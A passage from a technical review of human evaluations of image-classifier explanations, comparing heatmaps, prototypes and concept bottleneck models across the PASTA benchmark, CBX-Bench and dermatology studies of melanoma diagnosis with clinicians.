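Twenty-four people with varied knowledge of birds and machine learning tried all 12 combinations of four presentations and three types of explanation. They ranked the presentations but not the types, so the study doesn't show whether people prefer concepts or heatmaps. Participants preferred overlays to static explanations and found that overlays made it easiest to connect pixels with meanings. Overlays named the regions that heatmaps highlighted and showed where concepts appeared in the image, which suggests that heatmaps and concepts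 each lack the information that overlays added.

The static concept explanation was a bar chart that crossed out the names of concepts the bird lacked, and it confused 16 of the 24 participants. Six people worked out what the chart meant by editing the bird and watching the bars change. But 12 found the editing overwhelming, since six menus with two options each allow 64 versions of the bird. In 61 of the 72 trials with these menus, participants tried one change at a time and undid it before trying the next.

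The confusion over the bar chart is a reason for caution about the Merlin interviews, because people may like an explanation for its familiar features and still misread it. In the interactive study, ratings of how well participants thought they understood the model also did not differ significantly between presentations.

### The PASTA ratings

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) introduces PASTA, the largest collection of ratings, built to compare heatmaps and concept explanations on the same questions. Its 1,000 images come from four datasets: one of scenes, such as shops and homes; one of 16 kinds of everyday objects, people and animals; one of cats, dogs and cars; and one of monuments in four architectural styles.

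The researchers applied 14 heatmap methods and six concept methods to several networks, which gave 46 combinations of method and network. For each image, they selected about 21 of the 46 explanations. Five people then answered six questions about each, on a scale from 1 to 5:

$$21{,}100 \text{ explanations} \times 5 \text{ raters} \times 6 \text{ questions} = 633{,}000 \text{ ratings}$$

All these ratings came from 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37, who received training in deep learning and explanation methods and attended weekly meetings to clear up confusion. The totals imply that each person rated about 4,400 explanations, although the appendix gives the number as 147. Either way, there were far more explanations than people, and we can't tell from the 633,000 ratings how people with other backgrounds would respond.

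The raters first answered the question "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?" No other study covered here measures plausibility so directly for both heatmaps and concepts. The raters then judged whether the explanation was trustworthy and easy to understand, and whether people of different backgrounds and cultures could understand it. In the last two questions, they judged how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image slightly and when they altered it strongly.

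The concept explanations came from four kinds of CBM. The original design by Koh and colleagues and X-NeSyL, which finds concepts with an object detector, learned concepts from annotated images. The other two, CLIP-linear and CLIP-QDA, used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to score how well each concept's name fitted the image, so they needed no concept annotations.

Raters saw the original image on the left and the explanation on the right. A heatmap explanation coloured the image, while a concept explanation assigned scores to named concepts. The available names depended on the collection:

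| Images | Number of concepts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals (two collections) | 39 | ear, muzzle, tail, wheel, headlight |
| Monuments | 15 | pointed arch, ogee arch, broken pediment |
| Scenes | 80 | bed, oven, laptop, bus |

Some of these names suit their labels better than others. A guidebook might mention pointed arches to explain why a building is Gothic. But the list for animals barely helps separate a cat from a dog, since both have ears, eyes, a nose and a tail. The list also has no colours or textures, and a rater who would explain "cat" by face shape or whiskers would find neither on it.

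### How large the preference for heatmaps is

Kazmierczak and colleagues report that raters preferred heatmaps on every question except the one about strong changes to the image. They suggest that heatmaps may take less mental effort to read, but leave the cause for later work. Their main evidence is a chart without printed values. The appendix, however, lists the average scores for each of the 46 combinations, and a simple average of these shows almost no gap:

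| Question | Heatmaps (38 combinations) | Concepts (8 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches my own explanation | 2.83 | 2.84 |
| Can be trusted | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Easy to understand | 3.48 | 3.40 |
| Understandable to a wide range of people | 3.46 | 3.38 |
| Changed after a slight change to the image (lower is better) | 2.62 | 2.59 |

One heatmap score is missing for the question about raters' own explanations, so the average in the table uses the same combination's trust score instead. Weighting each combination by its number of ratings could also shift the averages. But the two formats tied on the question closest to plausibility, and a strong general preference for heatmaps would probably show more clearly in these scores.

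The researchers also looked at each rater's 12 favourite techniques. Only two of the 11 most popular techniques overall used concepts, which they take as a sign that raters preferred heatmaps. However, only eight of the 46 combinations used concepts, so we would expect about two of the 11 to use them even if raters had no preference. If we count by method instead, six of the 20 used concepts, so we would expect about three of the 11.

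The choice of network mattered much more than the choice between heatmaps and concepts. This table breaks down the scores for matching the rater's own explanation:

| Type of explanation | Combinations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc heatmaps for ResNet50 | 13 | 3.15 |
| Post-hoc heatmaps for CLIP | 11 | 2.72 |
| Post-hoc heatmaps for a vision transformer | 13 | 2.60 |
| Heatmap from a by-design model (B-cos) | 1 | 2.86 |
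| Concepts, explanation taken from the CBM itself | 3 | 2.55 |
| Concepts, importance computed by a post-hoc method | 5 | 3.01 |

People preferred heatmaps to these concept explanations when the model was ResNet50, but preferred the concept explanations when it was the vision transformer. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that researchers may have designed many heatmap methods with ResNet50 in mind.

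The last two rows bear on the claim that building an explanation into a model makes it more humanlike. All the concept explanations came from CBMs, but for five combinations, the researchers used LIME, SHAP or a similar post-hoc method to work out how much each concept mattered. These scored higher on average than the explanations taken from the model itself. The CLIP-QDA model allows the cleanest comparison because its concepts and predictions stay the same:

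- its own explanation scored 2.20
- LIME applied to its concepts scored 2.69
- SHAP applied to its concepts scored 3.09

The model's own explanation is a counterfactual: it describes how the concepts would have to change to change the label. Raters may have found this an unnatural answer to the question. Even so, ratings for explanations of the same model in the same vocabulary differed by almost a full point. The highest score for any concept explanation, 3.28, also came from a post-hoc method applied to a CBM. Only three of the 38 heatmap combinations scored higher.

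B-cos is the study's only by-design model for heatmaps. Its layers encourage the network's weights to line up with its inputs, so that the weights can serve as an explanation. It scored 2.86, below the 3.15 average for post-hoc heatmaps of an ordinary ResNet50. One model is too few for a general conclusion, but neither comparison suggests that a by-design model's own explanation is more plausible.

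### What the ratings track

The scores for trust and for matching the rater's own explanation never differed by more than 0.02 in the 45 combinations that had both. Raters apparently trusted an explanation to the extent that it matched their own. The question about trust therefore seems to have measured plausibility again, in line with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument.

Fifteen of the raters also wrote down what made them recognise the class in an image and drew boxes around the parts that helped. Concept explanations that shared more words with these written reasons scored slightly higher, as they should if the question measures plausibility. Surprisingly, heatmap scores had some correlation with the total heat and with the heat outside the boxes, but not with the heat inside them. Raters may have responded more to a heatmap's overall look than to whether it highlighted the parts they would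 have chosen.

The researchers then compared the ratings with automatic metrics, though only for heatmaps. They measured faithfulness with a variant of the blanking test in the Grad-CAM paper that disturbs the hot and cool regions separately. Disturbing the cool regions should barely change the network's prediction, and disturbing the hot regions should change it a lot. If $d_{\text{cool}}$ and $d_{\text{hot}}$ are the average changes in the predicted probability, the score is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

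$$F = \frac{2SN}{S+N}, \qquad \text{where} \quad S = e^{-d_{\text{cool}}} \quad \text{and} \quad N = 1 - e^{-d_{\text{hot}}}$$

Suppose that disturbing the cool regions changes the probability by 0.1 and disturbing the hot regions changes it by 0.5. Then $S$ is 0.90, $N$ is 0.39 and the score is about 0.55. (The full procedure also tries different amounts of disturbance and keeps the best result.)

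The table shows how these scores and two other automatic metrics correlated with the ratings for matching the rater's own explanation:

| Automatic metric | Rank correlation with the rating |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, black patches | 0.08 |
| Faithfulness, uniform noise | −0.04 |
| Faithfulness, Gaussian noise | −0.03 |
| Faithfulness, ROAD (a more careful way of removing pixels) | −0.05 |
| Instability (how much the heatmap changes when uniform noise is added) | −0.33 |
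| Sparseness (how concentrated the heat is) | −0.13 |

Raters slightly preferred stable, spread-out heatmaps, and their ratings had almost no relation to faithfulness. This is good evidence that a plausible heatmap need not be faithful, but weaker evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated, because the faithfulness metric may not be sensitive enough. Every heatmap method had an average ROAD score of 0.02 on both CLIP and the vision transformer, so the scores barely distinguished good heatmaps from bad ones on those networks.

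A further experiment shows what can happen when researchers optimise for plausibility. The researchers trained a model to predict the human ratings, and its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with them. They then used it to alter RISE, a post-hoc method that hides random parts of an image and finds which masks keep the class score high. The altered version gives each mask the weight

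$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{human}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{class}}$$

where $S_{\text{human}}$ is the predicted rating, $S_{\text{class}}$ is the network's score for the class, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For one image with the label "home or hotel", moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 and cut the faithfulness score from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap began to highlight regions that had not mattered and omit others that had. In a second example, the predicted rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 with little loss of faithfulness, so the cost varies.

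### How much raters disagree about concept explanations

In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) found that an average rating can hide a lot of disagreement. They asked people to compare explanations from three recent CBMs for 300 photographs of birds, everyday objects and places. For each photograph, raters saw the true label and two models' predictions, with up to five concepts for each prediction. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad.

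The researchers selected the concepts by multiplying each concept's value by its weight, as in the sparrow table, and keeping the five largest contributions. They rescaled these to add up to 1 and dropped any below 0.01. Three people, mostly students, judged each of the 900 comparisons:

| Agreement among the three raters | Comparisons | Share | Share expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
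| All three agreed | 283 | 31.4% | 11.1% |
| Two agreed | 508 | 56.4% | 66.7% |
| No majority | 109 | 12.1% | 22.2% |

The last column is calculated as if each rater chose at random, with equal chances, among the first explanation, the second and a tie. The actual raters agreed only a little more often. Two of the three raters, picked at random, would have agreed on about 50% of the comparisons, against 33% by chance. These figures count "equally good" and "equally bad" as the same answer, so they slightly understate the disagreement.

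The two studies' agreement figures are not comparable. The PASTA raters appear more consistent, with an agreement score of 0.85 out of 1 on whether an explanation matched their own, but that score compares each rater's answer with the most common answer among five people, including the rater's own, and gives partial credit for near misses.

Some of the disagreement in CBX-Bench probably arose because the explanations being compared were similar. The majority answer was a tie in 172 comparisons. But if people often disagree about which of two concept lists is better, "the explanation a person would give" is not a single standard for a model to meet. Studies of plausibility should at least report how well one person's explanation matches another's, because a model can hardly be expected to match people better than they match each other.

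Karadag and colleagues also had five multimodal language models score each explanation from 1 to 9 and added up the scores. The totals matched 70.7% of the clear human preferences (a random ranking would match 50%) and 83.3% of those on which all three raters agreed. The researchers then used these AI judges to score two more CBMs. On the bird photographs, the CBMs' scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest-scoring model classified 83.0% of the birds correctly, and the highest-scoring model 76.9%. These were the two added models, which no human had rated, so their exact scores should be treated with caution, but they suggest that the quality of concept explanations varies widely between CBMs and does not simply follow accuracy.

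### Why the bird app and PASTA point in different directions

The two papers conflict less than their stated conclusions suggest. Merlin users mainly favoured prototypes, which PASTA did not include, and PASTA's raters scored heatmaps and concepts about equally. The remaining difference, still unexplained, is that Merlin users were mostly positive about concepts but divided about heatmaps.

Expertise in birds is an obvious candidate, but the interviews give it little support. Sorting the participants by background shows who named prototypes as their favourite:

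| Level of knowledge | Birds | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Medium | 5 of 6 | 5 of 8 |
| High | 5 of 7 | 3 of 5 |

Experienced birders were only slightly more likely than novices to choose prototypes, and the groups are too small for the difference to mean much. There is no comparable count for concepts. Training in AI may have mattered more, since Merlin users who knew little about AI found the numbers in concept explanations overwhelming, while those who knew a lot found all four formats intuitive. PASTA's raters learned about explanation methods before they started, so they may have been more comfortable with both heatmaps and concept scores.

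The difficulty of the labels is a more convincing reason. To explain why a picture shows a dog, a person might point at the dog, and a heatmap does the same. To explain why a wren is a Marsh Wren and not a House Wren, a person has to mention something like the white eyebrow. A heatmap that covers the whole bird is useless for this, which was the Merlin users' main complaint. Concepts are less useful for easy labels, because "ear" and "tail" are poor reasons for choosing "dog" over "cat".

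Using mock-ups probably helped the part-based formats too. Designers can choose sensible parts and draw boxes around them, but a trained model may match patches that people see as unrelated. The real prototypes in HIVE did not consistently help people more than heatmaps did. In PASTA, which also used real models, concept explanations ranged from among the least plausible to among the most plausible. Interviews about well-designed examples can't show how often a real model would produce similar ones.

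The evidence only partly supports a general preference for pictures over text. Merlin users tended to prefer prototypes to concepts because prototypes were visual, but heatmaps are also visual and were much less popular. The preference for overlays in the interactive study suggests that people want to see both where a feature is and what it is.

The studies also collected different kinds of judgement. Merlin users saw all four formats for the same bird and could say which they liked best, while PASTA's raters scored each explanation separately. Karadag and colleagues chose direct comparisons for CBX-Bench because raters find it hard to keep numerical scores consistent across images and classes. Inconsistent scoring in PASTA could have hidden a real preference in either direction.

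The difficulty of the labels would be the easiest of these reasons to test, because Kazmierczak and colleagues have released their data. If difficulty matters, concept explanations should do better against heatmaps on the monuments than on the cats and dogs, since the names used for the monuments include the details that distinguish one style from another.

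## Melanoma diagnosis explained in dermatologists' own criteria

Named concepts ought to help with a label as difficult as melanoma. Dermatologists tell it apart from a nevus, an ordinary mole, by examining magnified images for criteria such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that names these criteria and outlines where it found them. They tested it with 116 clinicians, and compared the regions highlighted by the system and by an ordinary network with those clinicians had marked. This looks like a direct test of whether by-design explanations are closer to human ones.

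They object that plain heatmaps invite confirmation bias, because a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted area may wrongly assume that the network used it.

### How the system learned the criteria

Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi. They chose from a list of ten melanoma criteria and eight nevus criteria, and outlined where each chosen criterion appeared. They already knew the biopsy result, so their annotations record how dermatologists justify a diagnosis, which may differ from how they reach one.

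The researchers trained a ResNet50 network to predict the criteria. A fixed rule then outputs "melanoma" if the network detects at least two melanoma criteria. For example, the system would output melanoma for grey patterns with black dots, but nevus for grey patterns alone. This makes the system a concept bottleneck model with an unusually simple last step.

The locations come from Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap for each criterion. The explanation therefore combines by-design concepts with a post-hoc heatmap. During training, the researchers also pushed each heatmap towards the region the dermatologists had outlined. They measured the match with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match):

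$$D = \frac{2\sum_i a_i h_i}{\sum_i a_i + \sum_i h_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the heatmap's value at position $i$, and $h_i$ is 1 inside the dermatologists' outline and 0 outside it. If the heatmap fully highlights ten cells, the outline covers ten cells, and they share five, then $D$ is 2 × 5 / 20 = 0.5. The training objective was

$$L = L_C + 10\,(1 - \bar{D})$$

where $L_C$ is the error in predicting the criteria and $\bar{D}$ is the average match across criteria and images.

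Two dermatologists who advised on the display said coloured heatmaps hid the mole, so the system draws an outline around the most important area instead. It also prints the name of the criterion and whether the evidence for it is strong.

These additions did not reduce accuracy. The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on melanomas and on nevi, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary ResNet50.

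### The regions clinicians marked

Before seeing any AI output, the clinicians diagnosed each image and marked the regions that supported their diagnosis. The average Dice overlap with these regions was 0.48 for the system's Grad-CAM maps and 0.39 for the ordinary network's (P < 0.0001). For two regions of equal size, these scores would mean that they share 48% and 39% of their area, respectively.

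The difference is real but is weak evidence about by-design models in general, because Grad-CAM produced both sets of maps. Only the system had trained on dermatologists' outlines, and its training objective rewarded almost the same overlap measure that the test used. The test was still partly independent of the training, since it used new images and compared the maps with the study participants' own markings. The result shows that a network can learn to highlight regions that better match the ones clinicians mark, but not whether the named criteria contributed to the improvement.

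Two more networks would separate these effects: one that predicts the criteria without training on the outlines, and an ordinary network that does train on them. The first is clearly practical, since Jalaboi (2022) introduced such a network, DermX, a forerunner of Chanda and colleagues' system, along with DermX+, which adds training on the outlined regions. The second network's heatmaps would probably also match the outlines better, since Belharbi and colleagues used similar training to make the heatmaps of ordinary face classifiers match expert maps better.

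Part of the gain may also come from ignoring the surrounding skin. The system's maps were on average 35.9 times as strong inside the mole as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. Ignoring the background is useful because rulers and surgical pen marks usually lie there and can mislead a network. But a map that coloured the whole mole would do the same and explain very little. The ordinary network has no criteria, so the comparison can't test whether the region labelled "grey patterns" is where clinicians saw grey patterns.

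An overlap of 0.48 is hard to judge without knowing how well the regions marked by different clinicians match each other. Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova (2023), in *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks*, provide a rough guide from photographs of six other skin conditions, such as acne and psoriasis. They compared each of eight dermatologists' markings with the combined markings of the other seven, using a measure similar to Dice, and found an average overlap of 0.66. Grad-CAM maps from 11 ordinary networks scored between 0.35 and 0.46 against the markings of all eight.

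The choice of network therefore changed the score by 0.11 in that benchmark, slightly more than the 0.09 difference between the two networks in the melanoma study. The lowest-scoring networks included ResNet50, the type that Chanda and colleagues used for their main comparison. When they repeated the comparison with eight types of network, the trained maps matched clinicians better for six of them.

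A low overlap does not always mean that a network used the wrong evidence. In the benchmark, older networks tended to highlight one typical spot, while newer ones highlighted the whole affected area. Jalaboi and colleagues point out that nobody has established which kind of highlighting users prefer.

### The criteria clinicians chose

The clinicians also chose criteria from the list, so the researchers could compare their reasons directly with the system's. For two lists, the Dice coefficient is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the lists' lengths. If a clinician picks three criteria and the system picks two, with one in common, the coefficient is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

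The average overlap between the system's reasons and a clinician's was 0.27, which is low in absolute terms but close to the 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image. Chanda and colleagues call the system's alignment with clinicians strong.

The averages include cases where the two diagnoses differed, so few reasons could be shared. When both the system and the clinician diagnosed melanoma, the overlap between their reasons was 0.46. When both diagnosed a nevus, it was only 0.23, partly because of the criterion "melanoma simulator", which means a nevus that looks like a melanoma. One dermatologist had chosen it for most of the nevi when annotating the images, and the researchers kept every criterion that any annotator chose for an image. It became the system's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus, and many participants disagreed with it. The label also doesn't name a particular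 feature for a clinician to check.

The study has no comparable score for a post-hoc method because the ordinary network did not output any criteria. A post-hoc concept method could have produced a list of criteria for that network, so the study does not show whether building the criteria into the model brought its reasons closer to the clinicians'.

### Accuracy, confidence and trust

The 116 clinicians were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one specialist nurse. Each diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart: first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanations.

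| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Agreed with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis improved the clinicians' accuracy, but adding the explanations made no significant further difference (P = 0.34). Even with explanations, the clinicians were less accurate than the AI alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses these data to argue for combining independent human and AI judgements instead of showing clinicians the AI's advice.

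Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%. Both increases were statistically significant, but they were smaller than these percentages suggest. The averages in the table, calculated from the reported scores for certain and uncertain predictions, rose by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, or 3.5%. The reported percentages are probably averages of each image's percentage change, which give extra weight to increases from low scores. For example, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100%, while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as −50%.

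Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique used to make these images, tended to gain slightly more from the explanations (correlation 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added. Explanations in experts' terms may therefore be of little use to non-experts, even if experts find them plausible.

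### When a plausible explanation accompanies a wrong diagnosis

The researchers expected clinicians to trust the system more when its explanations overlapped with their own. When clinician and system gave the same diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.087. It was 0.23 for melanoma and −0.1 for nevi, where the unpopular "melanoma simulator" explanation may have interfered. The correlation was not significant (−0.05) when clinicians had seen no explanations, which suggests that the explanations had some effect on trust.

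That effect helps only if overlapping reasons are a sign that the diagnosis is correct. Suppose a benign mole has grey patterns and black dots near its edge. The system detects both and outputs "melanoma". A clinician who checks the explanation will find both features where the system outlined them. The explanation is plausible and describes how the system reached its answer, but the answer is wrong because the criteria are imperfect signs of melanoma.

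In the study, clinicians agreed with the system's wrong diagnoses 4.8 percentage points more often when they saw explanations, although the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). If the system was right on 81% of the images, the overall agreement figures imply that agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from about 80% to 82%. Explanations that produced appropriate trust, in Löfström and colleagues' sense, would have raised agreement with correct diagnoses and lowered it with wrong ones. Instead, clinicians seem to have become slightly more willing to agree with both kinds, which would explain why their accuracy barely changed.

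Warnings of uncertainty had little effect on clinicians' trust. The display distinguished "strong evidence" from "some evidence", but average trust was 6.95 when the system was certain and 6.96 when it was not.

Wrongly accepting a diagnosis of melanoma usually leads to an unnecessary removal, while wrongly accepting a diagnosis of nevus can leave a cancer in place. The study found that trust rose with overlap only for melanoma diagnoses, and not for nevus diagnoses, where this effect would be most dangerous. With a better list of nevus criteria, trust might rise with overlap for those diagnoses too.

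Explanations have also failed to protect clinicians in another field. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop reflects the AI's predictions and explanations together, so it does not show that the explanations caused it.

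### The eye-tracking study

A later experiment did find an improvement in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while seeing an AI's diagnoses, then diagnosed the same images at least two weeks later with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013), a gain of slightly less than half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

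The researchers suggest that the result may have differed because the newer system was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and the display showed only the most confident explanation instead of all of them. But the explanations always came second, so part of the gain could have come from seeing the images again. The researchers think this unlikely because studies have found that radiologists remember few of the medical images they have seen. A control group that saw the AI's diagnosis alone both times would have tested this.

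To train the newer system on images without annotated criteria, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria. As they describe it, the diagnosis no longer follows from the criteria as it did in the first system. A dermatologist would see the same kind of explanation as before, but the network could in principle output "melanoma" for reasons unrelated to the criteria it names. This matters for the claim about by-design models, because the better result supports showing dermatologists familiar criteria whether or not the model uses them to decide.

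Eye tracking recorded how often participants' gaze paused on a point:

| Average number of pauses per image | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed with the AI | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Participants looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not it gave explanations. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference in how closely participants looked with and without explanations.

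The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) press release *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists* reports less fatigue and lower cognitive stress with explanations. But the number of pauses rose with explanations, and Chanda and colleagues treat more pauses as a sign of greater mental effort. Some of the increase may reflect the extra text and outlines on the screen. Harder images attracted more pauses without explanations (correlation 0.14) but not with them (0.01), which could be the basis for the release's claim. However, when the researchers analysed the webcam and eye-tracking-device groups separately, both groups still showed a correlation of 0.13 with explanations.

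### Other recent tests with doctors

Doctors can also like post-hoc heatmaps. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) asked 15 pathologists to rate five heatmap methods for a system that grades prostate cancer. Most found the explanations helpful, and they rated a variant of Grad-CAM highest. The researchers chose slides that the AI had graded fairly accurately and included no concept explanations, so we can't tell from the ratings whether heatmaps help pathologists catch errors or whether the pathologists would have preferred named criteria.

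*Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) describes a system that explains its diagnoses with measurements of asymmetry, border and colour, features that dermatologists commonly check. Dermatologists found the explanations consistent with their intuition, but only three took part, and each reviewed just six reports.

*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* extends the approach to tissue images and partly addresses the "melanoma simulator" problem. Three pathologists outlined named features in each of 1,015 images, and the network learned what fraction of them had chosen each feature at each point. If only one chose a feature, the training target was about 0.33 rather than 1. A single annotator's habit would therefore carry less weight than it did in the melanoma system. The network also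 marked the areas of each cancer grade as accurately as one trained directly on the grades, with Dice scores of 0.713 and 0.691, respectively.

The pathologists agreed well on the grades but much less on the features that justified them. For some features, agreement in some groups was no better than chance. Training a network on the spread of opinion preserves these disagreements, but its explanations will still include reasons that many pathologists would not give.

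## How many concepts a person can use

The melanoma system chose its reasons from 18 criteria, but many concept explanations use much longer lists. Koh and colleagues' bird models have 112 concepts, and some post-hoc methods use all of the nearly 1,200 in Broden, a collection of annotated photographs. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how well people cope with longer lists and examined whether the concepts suit the networks they explain.

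### The test with 8, 16 and 32 concepts

The explanations were for a network that sorts photographs into types of scene, such as "bedroom". The researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the network's label from the objects in a photograph, and varied how many objects, or concepts, it could use. They showed each of 125 crowd workers one kind of explanation. Three groups saw 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example photographs for each scene.

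Participants in the concept groups marked each concept as present or absent in a photograph. The software used their marks to calculate a score for each of four scenes, and the participants then guessed which scene the network had chosen. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which marking every concept correctly would give the network's choice the highest score.

| Explanation | Participants | Present concepts recognised | Network's label predicted | Median time per photograph |
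|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% (± 27.7) | 64.8% (± 23.9) | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% (± 28.5) | 63.2% (± 26.9) | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% (± 24.9) | 63.6% (± 22.2) | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | 25 | – | 60.0% (± 30.2) | 11.6 s |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations. Participants would predict 25% of the labels correctly by guessing. With longer lists, they spent more time on each photograph but less on each concept (about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts, compared with 2.2 with 8), and they missed more of the concepts that were present. Even at 1.4 seconds each, checking all 112 bird concepts would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph.

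Prediction accuracy, however, barely changed with the length of the list. For the concept groups, the predicted scene was the one that scored highest according to the participants' marks, not one they guessed themselves. Participants made more mistakes with longer lists, but each mistake may have mattered less because the score was spread over more concepts.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites the study as evidence that people are most accurate with eight concepts. But out of 250 photographs, the eight-concept group got only four more right than the 16-concept group, and 12 more than the group with example photographs. Both differences could easily be chance in groups of 25 people who varied this much.

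The study had no heatmap group, so it can't show whether concepts help people more than heatmaps do. The researchers compared concepts with example photographs because an earlier study had found that people preferred such photographs to heatmaps. The task also differs from reading a CBM's explanation, where the model supplies the concept values and the user only has to check them.

### Where the limit of 32 comes from

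Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of participants' stated preferences. Participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often each matched the network's predictions. The most popular choice was 16 (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), while only 6% chose 64.

Although 94% of participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, almost three-quarters wanted no more than 16. The recognition results don't point to a threshold at 32 either, since recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, and nobody did the task with a longer list. The limit of 32 is best read as a rough upper end of what people without much knowledge of machine learning will accept. The researchers note that developers debugging a model might accept more. Bogani and colleagues' sparrow model, with six concepts,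 is well within the limit.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the label

Explaining a prediction of "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet and infers the room from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is realistic by training simple classifiers to detect concepts from a standard network's features. They scored concepts and scenes by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain a given concept or scene above those that don't.

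The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3% for learnability, higher than all five concepts that one post-hoc method used to explain it: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Each of the ten scenes examined had at least one concept in its explanation that was harder to learn than the scene. Across whole datasets, the median score was 7.6% for the Broden concepts, compared with 37.5% for scenes, and 2.3% for bird concepts, compared with 65.9% for bird species.

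The concept scores make the detectors look worse than they are because the measure treats every concept as rare. In the bird data, each concept is scored as if it appeared in only one image in 200. Suppose a detector finds 90% of striped chests and wrongly reports stripes on 10% of other birds. If half of all birds had striped chests, 90% of its detections would be correct, but if only one in 200 did, about 4% would be. Treating concepts as rare makes their scores comparable with those for species, but a low score doesn't mean that the detector is useless.

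The researchers argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strict, because several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. A network that is often unsure about toilets, showers and bathtubs could still be confident that a room with signs of all three is a bathroom. But the results do give good reason to suspect that some concepts appear in explanations because they tend to accompany the label, not because the network detects them.

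### Different datasets, different explanations

Post-hoc concept methods such as TCAV need images with labelled concepts, which usually come from a different dataset than the network's training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

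Dogs appear in 12% of the images in the Pascal dataset but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k, and "dog" was a top concept for cornfields only with Pascal.

The researchers also computed TCAV's concept vectors for 32 concepts with each dataset and measured how similar the two vectors for each concept were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The average similarity was 0.078, even though the vectors from both datasets detected their concepts fairly well.

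Using a different dataset can reverse an explanation. In the earlier TCAV example, the concept vector was (0.8, 0.6), and a photograph with gradient (2, −1) had a derivative of 1.0, so it counted towards the concept's score. A second dataset might give the vector (−0.6, 0.8), at right angles to the first. The photograph's derivative would then be −1.2 − 0.8 = −2.0, so it would no longer count.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data. They suggest checking this by retraining the network's last layer to reproduce its original labels on each dataset. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those labels on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so a linear explanation built from either dataset's concepts would probably miss at least 24% of the network's decisions.

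A CBM trained on annotated images has an advantage here because its explanation comes from its own weights and doesn't need a second dataset. The model still depends on the people who annotated its training images, as the "melanoma simulator" criterion showed.

### What a top-five list leaves out

A model's designers can keep a long list of concepts and show users only the largest contributions. This invented example has 100 concepts, all of which count slightly towards both species:

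| | Savannah sparrow | Le Conte's sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest contributions, added up | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Other 95 contributions | 95 × 0.04 = 3.8 | 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 |
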